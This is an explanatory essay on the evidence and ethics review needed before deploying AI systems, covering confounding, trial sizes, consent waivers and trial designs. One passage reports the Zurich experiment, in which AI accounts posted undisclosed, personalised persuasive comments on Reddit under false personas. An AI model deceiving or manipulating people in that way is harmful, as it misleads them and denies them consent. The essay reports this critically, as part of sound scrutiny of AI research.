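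The rule is harder to apply when a condition changes by itself. Glasziou and colleagues rank conditions by how well doctors can predict what would happen without treatment. A stuck bead is at the predictable end. Depression, which fluctuates, is much less predictable, and events that may never happen, such as a stroke, are the least predictable. Crashes, attacks and suicide attempts belong in that last group too. Nobody can observe a chatbot preventing one person's suicide attempt, so the evidence has to come from comparing rates in large groups.

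A huge effect also shows only that a treatment works better than what came before it. Surgery for severe heartburn cut the share of patients with abnormal test results from 95% to 5%, a ratio of about 20. Glasziou and colleagues thought the operation obviously worked, but they still wanted a trial comparing it with drugs. Worrall wrote in 2008 that nobody would ever run a randomised trial of removing the appendix for appendicitis. Within ten years, researchers had run four, comparing surgery with antibiotics, and the results suggested that some patients could avoid the operation.

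### Why confounding can fake a twofold difference but rarely a tenfold one

Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot has no effect on suicide attempts. In a year, 2% of people with supportive friends and family attempt suicide, and 7% of isolated people do. Isolated people make up 20% of the chatbot's users and 70% of non-users. For every 1,000 people in each group:

- **Users:** 800 × 2% + 200 × 7% = 30 attempts
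- **Non-users:** 300 × 2% + 700 × 7% = 55 attempts

Non-users have 1.8 times as many attempts, and a careless analyst would conclude that the chatbot prevents nearly half of them.

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, worked out the most that a hidden difference like this can do. Let *a* be how many times more common the risky trait is in one group than in the other, and *b* be how many times the trait multiplies the risk. The largest rate ratio that the trait can produce by itself is

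*a* × *b* ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1).

In the example, both numbers are 3.5, so the limit is 12.25 ÷ 6, or about 2.04. Raising both to 10 gives a limit of only 5.26. The formula can also be run backwards to find how strong the hidden difference must be:

| Rate ratio to explain away | Value needed if *a* and *b* are equal |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 19.5 |
| 20 | 39.5 |

If either number is smaller than the one in the table, the other must be larger. For a trait to create a false tenfold difference, it would have to be about 20 times as common in one group and also multiply the risk by about 20. Researchers would probably notice a trait like that, but they can easily miss one for which both numbers are 3 or 4. This happened with hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies suggested that it protected women from heart disease, with a relative risk of about 0.5, but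 randomised trials then showed that it increased the risk.

AI developers can create unusually strong confounding by deciding which cases their system handles. For example, a medical AI might pass every difficult case to a doctor. If half the doctor's cases are difficult, and difficult cases go wrong ten times as often as easy ones, the doctor's cases will go wrong 5.5 times as often as the AI's even if the two are equally skilled. Here *a* has no upper limit because the AI handles no difficult cases. The formula also covers only confounding, so it does not correct for the bias that arises when a company counts its successes and loses track of users who left or died.

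Medical reviewers also give some weight to smaller effects. Under GRADE, a system for rating evidence, they may raise the rating of a rigorous observational study by one level for a twofold effect and by two levels for a fivefold effect, according to *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*. Raising the rating one level for a twofold effect looks generous, because a moderate hidden difference between the groups could produce the whole effect.

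Razavi, Glasziou and colleagues (2019), in *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals of Drugs and Devices*, examined 677 applications and found that the FDA had approved 68 without randomised trials. Only 9 of those had a relative risk of 10 or more. The FDA was more likely to ask for a later trial when the effect was smaller, but the researchers found no clear threshold.

### Dramatic results that shrank

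Confounding is not the only thing that can exaggerate an effect. Small randomised trials also produce dramatic results that later disappear.

In *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker*, Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues tested whether a fivefold effect in one trial could make further trials unnecessary. They searched about 85,000 sets of results in the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews, for pairs in which one trial found an effect that size and a later, much larger trial studied the same question. They found 44 pairs. The later trial found a smaller effect in 43 of them, and in 19 it found no significant effect in the same direction.

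The early trials had a median of 99 participants and 14 events, such as deaths or recoveries. If two groups of equal size split 14 events 12 to 2, the ratio is six. If two of those 12 events had happened in the other group instead, the ratio would be 2.5. Researchers run many small trials, so some will get a lopsided split by luck, and anyone who searches for dramatic results will pick out those trials. Early results with stronger statistical evidence were much more likely to hold up, and later trials confirmed 19 of the 21 that had p-values below 0.001.

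Peter McCulloch, who worked on both this study and the 2007 rule, reports in *The role of randomised trials in surgery* that the team had to keep raising the threshold, up to 20, before later trials confirmed every result. Only four trials in the database met that standard. A rule that was wrong a third of the time would still get four cases right in a row about one time in five, so 20 is not a proven safe level either.

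These were randomised trials, so the finding doesn't directly test the tenfold rule for observational evidence. A regulator should consider luck and confounding separately. With thousands of recorded events from a fleet of AI systems, luck is unlikely to distort the result much, but confounding may be serious. Luck alone can produce a misleading result in a pilot study with a dozen events, however carefully its researchers assigned people to groups.

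### The heart drugs that worked on the wrong outcome

After a heart attack, some people have extra, irregular heartbeats. Doctors hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would prevent sudden death, and Worrall notes that the treatment became generally accepted. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), known as CAST, tested it. The trial enrolled only patients whose irregular beats one of the drugs had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

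NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were meant to treat, killed 43 people in the drug groups and 16 in the placebo groups. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early after excess deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

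A doctor could not have discovered that these drugs increased deaths just by watching patients closely. Among 20 patients, one or two would die within ten months on the drugs, compared with perhaps one without them, and every heart tracing from patients on the drugs would show the treatment working.

Irregular heartbeats were a surrogate outcome, and the tenfold rule gives no protection if someone applies it to a surrogate. Suppose an AI filter blocks 95% of a chatbot's messages about suicide methods as soon as an engineer switches it on. That twentyfold drop would be excellent evidence that the filter blocks messages, but it would not show that fewer people die, which is the claimed benefit.

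### The newborns whose doctors were right

Sometimes people who are confident of a benefit are right, and a trial then has a downside. *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* found strong evidence that a treatment greatly reduced deaths for only one treatment in the Cochrane database. It was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) for newborns with severe breathing failure. A machine pumps the baby's blood past a membrane that adds oxygen, then returns it to the body, bypassing the lungs.

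According to Worrall, in 1980 about 80% of babies with persistent high blood pressure in the lungs died. Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan began using ECMO, and about 80% of the babies they treated with it survived. The team was convinced that ECMO worked, but expected other doctors to demand a randomised trial.

To limit the number of babies who went without ECMO, the Michigan team changed the odds of getting each treatment as results came in. The method worked like drawing balls from an urn that started with one ball for each treatment and gained another ECMO ball each time a baby survived on ECMO. The first baby got ECMO and lived, and the second got conventional treatment and died. The other ten babies all got ECMO and survived.

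Many statisticians were not persuaded by a comparison with one baby. In a trial published in 1989, another team used ordinary randomisation and agreed to stop after four deaths in either group. All nine babies on ECMO survived, and four of the ten on conventional treatment died. The p-value was 0.054, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The team then gave ECMO to the next 20 babies, and 19 survived. A later British trial of 185 babies with a wider range of breathing problems also stopped early, because too many babies were dying on conventional treatment.

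Worrall argues that the original Michigan results were already convincing, even though the fall in deaths from 80% to 20% is only fourfold and so fails the tenfold rule. He asks instead whether anything else could plausibly have caused the fall. The Michigan team treated essentially all babies with the condition, so it had not selected the healthier ones. The staff made exceptional efforts, but Worrall doubts that this explains much of so large a change.

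The 1989 trial gives some reason for caution about this argument. Six of the ten babies on conventional treatment survived. If the death rate on that treatment had still been 80%, six or more would have survived less than 1% of the time. Either these babies were less ill than the earlier ones or ordinary care had improved. ECMO was still better, but the old records probably overstated its advantage.

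The ethical dispute depends on what counts as evidence. If only randomised trials count, nobody had good reason to think conventional treatment inferior, and all three trials were acceptable in that respect. But if the Michigan records also count, all three gave some babies a treatment that researchers had good reason to think worse. The statistician Stuart Pocock criticised the 1989 team for stopping too soon, arguing that weak evidence might delay the use of ECMO elsewhere and lead to more deaths. Clinical equipoise supports the trials if informed experts really did disagree, but Worrall argues that they may have disagreed because their view of evidence was too narrow.

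The 1989 team also asked for consent only from parents whose babies would get ECMO. The parents of the other ten babies never learned that there was a trial, or that other babies in it were getting a different treatment. That is hard to defend whether the earlier results were strong or weak. If they were weak, the team could have explained why.

Powell and colleagues propose a way to test a treatment whose benefit is said to be obvious, without starting with an untreated group. Their example is dostarlimab, a cancer drug that made tumours disappear in all of the first 12 patients. Researchers would randomly assign everyone to dostarlimab or one of two similar drugs. If relapses passed a preset limit, such as 10%, for all three drugs, new patients would be randomly assigned to the best of them or to standard treatment. A regulator could set a similar limit for an AI system, but only where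 bad outcomes would be common and quick without the system. If only 9% of people would attempt suicide within a year without a chatbot, a useless chatbot could stay under a 10% limit.

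## What research ethics boards ask of an AI trial

Even when experts disagree enough to justify a trial, a research ethics board must approve the rest of the plan. Most US boards apply the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with people (Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Outside experts may advise but not vote, and many boards will need their help to review a language model.

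Suppose researchers want to test the hypothetical chatbot claim described earlier. They plan to recruit 600 adults leaving psychiatric hospital after a suicide attempt. A computer will assign half of them to the chatbot and half to a safety-planning app, and everyone will get usual care. Participants will answer weekly questions about suicidal thoughts, and a clinician will phone anyone whose answers are worrying. The researchers will also read the chatbot conversations.

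### The criteria for approval

The board first checks that the researchers have minimised the risks. The design must be sound, because a trial that is too small exposes people to risk without answering the research question. Where possible, researchers should use procedures that participants would undergo anyway. If the hospital already phones patients each week, for example, the trial could add its questions to those calls. For an AI system, the board should also ask what happens if the company updates the model during the trial, and what staff should do with the system's output.

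The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the benefits for participants and the importance of the knowledge. Under the Common Rule, the board doesn't count the risks of treatment that people would receive even if they stayed out of the study, or the long-range effects of applying the results, such as effects on public policy. A board therefore shouldn't reject the chatbot trial because a good result might lead hospitals to cut staff. A regulator deciding on general release does need to consider that possibility, and can't assume that the board already has.

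Researchers must select participants fairly, with extra safeguards for people who are vulnerable to pressure. The expert panel in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* recommended that researchers describe how the people in the AI's training data differ from those in the trial before enrolment begins. They should also decide in advance how large a performance gap between groups would lead them to modify the system or keep it out of use.

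The board next checks the consent form, which must open with the facts most likely to help someone decide whether to join. It must also cover foreseeable risks, alternatives, confidentiality and the right to leave without penalty. People in the chatbot trial would need to know that researchers will read their conversations, and whether the company may use those conversations to train other models.

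Finally, the board checks the plans for protecting privacy and monitoring the data for signs of harm. It reviews riskier studies at least once a year and can suspend one after unexpected serious harm.

Outside the United States, many boards follow the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research. *Risk Assessment of Medical Study Procedures* notes that the Declaration requires researchers to evaluate and justify all risks before a study starts. The Declaration is more specific than the Common Rule about what a new treatment should be compared with. Researchers must generally test it against the best proven treatment. If one exists, they may use a placebo only if they have compelling scientific reasons and participants face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm. If safety planning is the best proven option for these patients, replacing it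 with a sham app would be very hard to defend.

### Two ways of weighing the risks

The Common Rule requires risks to be "reasonable" but gives boards no method for deciding what is reasonable. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) describes the two main proposed methods.

Component analysis, which Paul Miller and Charles Weijer defend, separates possible treatments from procedures done only for research. Possible treatments, here the chatbot and the safety-planning app, must satisfy equipoise, be consistent with competent care, and carry risks that are reasonable given what participants might gain. If researchers read the conversations months later, that is done only for research, and they must minimise the loss of privacy. When participants are vulnerable, research-only procedures may carry at most slightly more than minimal risk.

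The weekly questions are harder to classify. They collect data, but they also trigger a phone call that could save someone's life. If the board treats them only as research, it must justify any distress they cause by the knowledge they produce, even though they may help the person answering more than they advance research.

David Wendler and Franklin Miller designed the net-risks test to avoid this sorting. The board first reduces the risks of every procedure. It then asks whether each procedure leaves participants worse off than the available alternatives, including doing nothing. If the phone calls will probably help participants more than the questions harm them, the questions pose no net risk. Any net risks must be low, and the social value of the study must justify them. The board then adds up the net risks of all the procedures, because several small risks can be large in total.

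Neither method lets researchers justify the loss of privacy by the chatbot's possible benefits, because they could offer the chatbot without reading the conversations. The board should also look for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls indirect net risks, which arise when one treatment undermines another. The chatbot would pose such a risk if participants began telling it things they would otherwise have told a therapist.

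In *Refuting the net risks test*, Weijer (2007) defended component analysis against that test. Bernabe and colleagues criticise both methods for combining tasks that should be separate: listing the risks, judging how much they matter, reducing them and making a decision. They suggest that board members score each option and weight each consideration, mainly to find out where the members disagree.

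Suppose two members agree that the chatbot scores 40 for safety and 80 for ease of access, and that the safety-planning app scores 60 and 50. The first member weights safety at 1 and access at 0.5, so the app wins by 85 to 80. The second weights both at 1, so the chatbot wins by 120 to 110. They need to discuss how much weight access should get, and another accuracy study wouldn't help them because they already agree on the evidence.

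### When a board can waive consent

A US board can waive consent under the Common Rule's general provision only if all five of these conditions hold:

- The study poses no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life or routine examinations.
- Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the study without it.
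- The waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Researchers will give participants relevant information afterwards whenever appropriate.

The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, adopted five matching criteria for its own studies in 2023. The chatbot trial would fail the first criterion and probably the second, because researchers can easily ask people leaving hospital for consent. A better candidate is an AI that suggests the order in which radiologists read routine scans, provided they still read every scan promptly. The hospital might switch the AI on and off on randomly chosen days.

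A hospital can still tell patients about the AI when an ethics board waives consent, and there is a good argument that it should. A patient who knows about the AI can ask about a late result or report a mistake that the researchers would otherwise miss. If knowing about the study would change people's behaviour and spoil the result, researchers have a reason to delay telling them, but not to withhold the information permanently.

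### Testing treatments on people who cannot consent

Since 1996, US regulators have allowed some randomised trials in which participants may die and cannot agree to take part. *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) describes the FDA rule that permits them as a narrow exception for emergency research. One example would be a trial of an AI that tells ambulance crews when to give drugs and shocks during a cardiac arrest. According to eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, the board must find that the trial meets seven conditions, and a doctor with no part in the trial must agree.

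1. **Need.** Patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers need valid evidence, which may come from a randomised trial with a placebo.
2. **No feasible consent.** Patients are too ill to consent, treatment must begin before anyone can consent for them, and researchers cannot reasonably identify likely patients in advance.
3. **Possible direct benefit.** Animal and other preclinical studies suggest that the treatment could help these patients, and its risks are reasonable given their condition and the standard treatment. For the ambulance AI, the preclinical evidence would probably come from simulations and old emergency records.
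4. **Need for the exception.** Researchers could not practicably run the trial without it.
5. **Attempts to get consent.** Researchers work out how long they have before treatment would be too late. They commit to trying to reach each patient's legal representative within that time, and to asking for consent if they can.
6. **Consent procedures.** The board approves a consent form for cases where someone can use it, and a way for relatives to object.
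7. **Extra protection.** Researchers consult the community, publish their plans beforehand and their results afterwards, and set up an independent data monitoring committee. If they can't reach a legal representative in time, they try to ask another family member whether they object.

Researchers must also tell the patient or family about the trial and their right to withdraw as soon as possible. If a board refuses the trial, it must give its reasons in writing. The company must then pass them to the FDA and to any other board considering a similar trial, so it can't seek a more lenient board without disclosing the refusal. HHS has a nearly identical waiver for research the FDA doesn't regulate, but UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings* notes that the HHS waiver excludes pregnant women and prisoners, among others.

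This exception wouldn't help the maker of a suicide-prevention chatbot, because most of the chatbot's users can consent and researchers can find them before a crisis. But the exception does undermine the general claim that deadly stakes rule out a trial, since the lack of a satisfactory treatment in an emergency is part of the case for running a trial.

### What a data monitoring committee does

A data monitoring committee is a small group, usually of clinicians and statisticians, that is independent of the researchers and the company. It examines the results during the trial and recommends whether to continue, change or stop it. The board that approved the trial usually can't do this, because it sees reports of individual harms without knowing how the two groups compare. In the suicide-prevention app trial by Bryan and colleagues, a monitoring board recommended ending enrolment early.

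Suppose the chatbot trial has recorded 12 suicide attempts after three months. The researchers don't know which group each attempt came from, but the committee does. Nine were in the chatbot group and three in the other. If the chatbot made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The committee might have someone review the nine people's conversations immediately and check the numbers again in a month. If several conversations contained dangerous advice, it could recommend a pause without waiting for stronger statistical evidence.

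Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If a committee checks five times and uses the usual 5% threshold each time, a system with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to have one at least once. Committees therefore agree on stricter thresholds for early checks. They often require stronger evidence to stop for benefit than for harm, because a trial that stops too early for benefit may not persuade anyone. In an AI trial, the committee also needs to know about every model update and failed safety alert, or it may combine results from two different systems.

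### Whether boards are ready for AI trials

*Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, by Youssef and colleagues, reports interviews with 11 investigators who had experience of AI trials in diabetic eye screening. The investigators thought that the usual principles of research ethics still applied, but they questioned whether boards were ready to assess the risks and benefits of AI, and whether patients understood how others might use their data after the trial. They also found it hard to define usual care, which varies between clinics and may already include another AI. The sample is too small and narrow to show how common these problems are, and the study did not test any board's decisions.

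Boards may also have had little practice with dangerous systems. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* examined 114 AI trials with available consent documents and rated 62 low risk, 49 medium risk and 3 high risk.

Boards disagree even about simple studies. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* cites a study that involved only a pamphlet and a questionnaire for elderly patients and their doctors, yet review requirements and approval times differed widely across 11 European countries, partly because their regulations differ. One board's refusal is therefore weak evidence that a trial would be unethical, and a developer's guess that a board would refuse is even weaker evidence. Under the Common Rule, a board that rejects a study must explain why in writing, so a regulator who is told that "no ethics board would allow it"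 should ask to see the rejection letter.

### Why a full release may need no board

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or chooses to regulate. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that releases a chatbot to everyone is usually selling a product, not doing research, so it doesn't need ethics board review. If it works with a federally funded university to withhold the chatbot from a randomly chosen half of its users and publish the results, it may well need review, even though fewer people would be exposed to the chatbot.

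The line between research and ordinary practice is unclear even in hospitals. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a hospital that tells half its nurses to use a checklist and compares the results. This might be research or ordinary quality improvement, in which case the nurses may not need patients' consent. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that randomisation alone may not turn an evaluation into research. The Common Rule also excludes authorised homeland security operations from its definition of research, so a government agency might install an AI weapons detector at every station without any board reviewing it.

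Technology companies constantly run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* points out that social media users rarely know about these tests, and that none of the usual protections for research participants apply. In one test, Facebook altered the emotional language in about 700,000 people's feeds for a week, according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*.

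University boards sometimes approve experiments without consent when a company handles all contact with users and gives the researchers only totals. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* reports an experiment approved on these grounds, which tested vaccine advertisements on Meta's platform in six countries. The arrangement protects users' privacy, but it would not help someone harmed by what the platform showed them.

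The gap gives companies a reason to release a system without studying it properly. A regulator can reduce that incentive by asking the questions an ethics board would ask about every risky release, whether or not the company calls it research.

### Do people object to experiments themselves?

The public may object to a trial of an AI system even when it would accept deploying the system untested. Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people on nine subjects, including the design of driverless cars. People often approved of giving everyone policy A or giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of an experiment to find out which was better, according to *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections* (2019). In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent infections by printing safety steps on doctors' badges or on a poster. Many participants accepted either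 plan but objected when the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argued in *Experimentation Aversion* that this result came from a statistical mistake. Suppose 20% of people dislike the badges and a different 20% dislike the poster. Only 20% oppose each plan, but 40% may dislike an experiment that uses both, even if nobody minds the randomisation. When Dietvorst and colleagues corrected for this, the effect disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested.

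Heck, Chabris, Watts and Meyer then ran five more studies, reported in *Is randomization repugnant?* (2020), in which each person judged both policies and the experiment comparing them. This design can detect people who accept both policies but reject the experiment, and the team found some.

*Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) later challenged this finding. Mažar and two colleagues repeated one of the original studies and got the same result, but they did not find a general aversion in six modified versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the team had changed too many things at once to know why the results differed. For example, the modified versions asked about several hospitals instead of one doctor and used six measures instead of one, and some of those measures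 still showed the aversion.

The effect seems real in the original scenarios, but nobody knows how often it would occur in decisions about AI. A regulator should still ask people who object to a trial whether they would also object to giving everyone the same untested system. If they wouldn't, their objection is probably not about the system's risks.

### Koko and the Reddit experiment

Koko is a nonprofit whose users send each other messages of emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had used the language model GPT-3 to help write messages to about 4,000 people. Users giving support could send the model's drafts unchanged or edit them first. Morris wrote that recipients rated these messages higher than ones written by people alone, but that the support stopped working once people learned a machine had helped.

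Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in and users knew about it. No ethics board had reviewed the project, and he argued that it would have been exempt. The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless behavioural studies of adults who agree in advance, but messages to people in distress do not fit that description well. As a private nonprofit, Koko may not have had to follow the rule.

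The project also produced little evidence about safety, because a high rating for one message doesn't show that the recipient was better off a week later. No ethics board was involved. A board would probably have asked for a clearer explanation to users, a plan for people in crisis and a more useful outcome measure.

Researchers at the University of Zurich consulted an ethics committee about their experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments there without revealing that an AI had written them. Some accounts claimed to belong to a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used another model to estimate the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts and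 personalise the argument. Their instructions to a model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The university's committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. Its non-binding advice was that the researchers should justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its moderators about the study only after collecting the data. The moderators said the team had switched from general arguments to personalised ones without returning to the committee. Under the Common Rule, researchers must get approval before changing a study, unless they need to remove an immediate danger.

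The researchers defended the study by saying it was important to know how well AI can manipulate people. That is a good reason to study persuasion, but it doesn't show that they had minimised the risks. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on old posts from the same forum without experimenting on its members. The Zurich team could also have recruited volunteers and told them that some of their opponents might be AI.

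After the moderators made the study public in April 2025, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments began. Consulting this community would probably have stopped the study, because its rules already prohibited what the researchers planned to do.

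## Whether a trial is infeasible, and designs that keep a comparison group

A trial may be infeasible even if an ethics board approves it. The reason usually given is that the trial would have to be too large, and a regulator can check this with a short calculation.

### How many people a trial needs

Let *p*₁ be the share of people who come to harm without the system over some period, and *p*₂ the share who come to harm with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

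*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. The 7.85 is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

The US suicide rate is about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year. If a system halved that rate, *p*₁ would be 0.00014 and *p*₂ would be 0.00007. The bracket would be about 0.00021 and the squared difference 0.0000000049, so each group would need about 336,000 people for a year. The result would depend on roughly 47 deaths in the group without the system and 24 in the group with it.

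| Outcome over one year | Without the system | With it | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempts, high-risk patients | 13% | 5% | 200 |
| Suicide attempts, high-risk patients | 13% | 10.4% | 2,400 |
| Deaths, general population | 14 per 100,000 | 7 per 100,000 | 336,000 |
| Deaths, general population | 14 per 100,000 | 11.2 per 100,000 | 2.5 million |

The top row uses the rates that Bryan and colleagues assumed when they planned their suicide-prevention app trial. The second row shows that the hypothetical 600-person chatbot trial in the previous section would be too small. If 13% of the control group attempted suicide, detecting a halving of attempts would take about 320 people per group, slightly more than the trial's 300. But the claim was only that attempts would fall by a fifth. Testing that would take about 4,800 people in total, so a good board would send the plan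 back.

A hospital is therefore right to say it can't run a trial with deaths as the outcome. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users can't make that claim, because it has enough users to fill both groups many times over. Its main obstacle is finding out who died, since a user who stops using their account may have died, recovered or switched to a competitor.

The company would have to ask consenting participants for their names and dates of birth and match them to death records. Grimon and Mills (2025) did similar matching in *Better Together?*, linking children in a child-protection trial to hospital records across a whole US state by name, date of birth and gender. The probability of a correct match was at least 95% for nearly all of them. If the matching missed half the deaths in both groups, the trial would need about twice as many people, which a large platform could manage.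 If it missed more deaths in one group than in the other, adding people would not correct the bias. The company should therefore collect these details before it assigns anyone to a group.

### Effects that spread between groups

When a system affects people who don't have it, researchers can randomise whole districts, schools or hospitals instead of individuals. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, recommend this when an algorithm can't be limited to particular people within a group.

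Randomizing whole places instead of individuals requires more people, because people in the same place tend to have similar outcomes and each extra person adds less information. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people in each place and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 people per district and a *ρ* of only 0.01, the trial needs about 11 times as many people. It also needs a good number of districts, because if one city gets driverless taxis and another doesn't, any other difference between the two could explain the result.

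When an algorithm rations something scarce, moving one family up the queue for a social worker's visit moves another family down. A trial that randomised families could therefore find a benefit when the model had only transferred help from one group to the other. Wilder and Zhou say that researchers should ideally randomise whole populations, but they admit that this is hard when the partner is a single agency. Newer methods can produce an estimate from one agency, but they require extra assumptions.

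The AI can also affect the control group, because a doctor who uses it for some patients may apply what they learn from it to the rest. Giving the AI to some doctors and not others avoids this, but medical AI trials often involve only a handful of doctors. Genin and Grote imagine a trial with three senior and three junior doctors. If three of the six are chosen at random to use the AI, all the senior doctors end up in the same group one time in ten. Genin and Grote also worry that doctors without the AI will work unusually hard to beat it. In one trial of an AI that spots growths in the bowel, researchers gave the control group a sham AI so that doctors wouldn't know which they had.

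### Versions that change and users who go elsewhere

A model may be outdated before its trial ends, and medical definitions can change too. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. International guidelines changed the definition in 2016, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. According to the paper, a trial running through such a change would face "catastrophic confounding".

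A new definition introduced during a trial reaches both groups on the same day, so the comparison stays fair as long as researchers count the same outcome, such as deaths, throughout. The result may be less relevant, though, because it describes a mixture of old and new practice.

Researchers can deal with updates by freezing the version, which gives a clear answer about a product that may soon disappear. Or they can give people whatever version the company currently supplies and record every change, which tests the product as customers receive it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines that nobody has yet tested in practice, favours fixing the version and watching for silent updates. A developer who says that updates make a trial pointless should also stop citing studies of its older versions, because the same objection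 applies to them.

People in the control group may use a rival chatbot. The guidelines advise researchers to track what people use, but to keep everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis. Removing control participants who used another chatbot would undo the randomisation, because they probably differ from the rest. But the measured difference shrinks when some people don't use what they were assigned. If 80% of one group and 30% of the other use a chatbot, the difference is about half the full effect, and the trial needs roughly four times as many people.

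Sometimes, though, the weaker contrast is the right one to use. If most people would use a rival product anyway, that product is part of the comparator, and a regulator deciding whether to admit another chatbot needs to know what it adds to the products already available.

### Running the system while nobody acts on it

In a silent trial, the system runs in its real setting but nobody acts on its output. A hospital might run a sepsis alarm in the background for three months and then check which patients became ill. This shows how accurate the alarm is on that hospital's patients and equipment, and how many false alarms staff would face. The trial costs little and changes nobody's care. The hospital should still decide beforehand what to do if someone notices an urgent warning.

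A silent trial can't show a benefit, because a benefit depends on what people do with the warning. Silent trials also work poorly for some systems. A weapons detector running silently at a station would produce plenty of evidence about false alarms but almost none about real attackers, unless testers walked through with dummy weapons. With a chatbot, each reply influences what the person writes next, so researchers can judge only one unsent reply at a time.

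According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a review of silent trials in healthcare found that researchers' methods varied hugely. Some trials measured things with no clinical use, and no formal guidelines exist. Passing a silent trial therefore means very little until the developer says what the trial measured and what result would have counted as a failure.

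The usual next step is a pilot, in which a few people use the system for real under close supervision. Wilder and Zhou value pilots for revealing practical problems but warn against using them to claim that a system works.

### Choosing at random who gets it first

An organisation that can't install a system everywhere at once can run a stepped-wedge trial, in which sites get the system in random order. For example, twelve hospitals might join three at a time, every two months, and the hospitals still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

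*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes one in Brazil, where 13 health centres are introducing LuAna, an AI that helps general practitioners read chest X-rays. It argues that the design is especially useful when people expect a benefit and would object to withholding it. Such a trial can be slow to start. This one formally opened in October 2024, but only three centres were ready by November 2025, and data collection began in January 2026.

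Because sites adopt the system in stages, most of the data without it come from early in the trial and most of the data with it come from late. Any other improvement over that period will look like a benefit of the system unless the analysis accounts for calendar time. The comparison also ends when the last site joins, so there will be no control group for measuring harms that take years to develop. And if nobody can halt the rollout, every site will have the system before anyone knows whether it works. The design makes sense for an organisation that was going to deploy anyway. A regulator who hasn't decided should require a review between steps, with the power to stop the rollout.

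A waiting list does the same thing with individuals. Half the applicants get the chatbot now and half get it in six months. This also satisfies the guidelines' suggestion that researchers offer the control group access afterwards. Researchers can measure the chatbot's effects only over the first six months. People who know that help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere, which would make the chatbot look better than it is. Nobody in immediate danger should be on a waiting list without proper care in the meantime.

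### Holding back a small group

A company can release a system to almost everyone but withhold it from a small random group. It can then keep comparing the two groups after release, when slow harms might appear.

The held-back group can be small. When the group that gets the system is very large, chance variation in its death rate hardly matters, and the held-back group needs only about 7.85 × *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² people. Detecting a halving of the death rate used above would take a held-back group of about 224,000, or roughly one person in 900 on a platform with 200 million users. Detecting a 20% fall would take about 1.4 million people, or 0.7% of users.

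Withholding an entire popular chatbot from a comparison group probably wouldn't work, because people would notice and use another one. Withholding a single feature, such as an automatic check-in message for users who seem distressed, is much easier. The company would still need to set an end date and have independent reviewers check the results, because withholding the feature would no longer be justified if it clearly saves lives.

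### When everyone can already use the system

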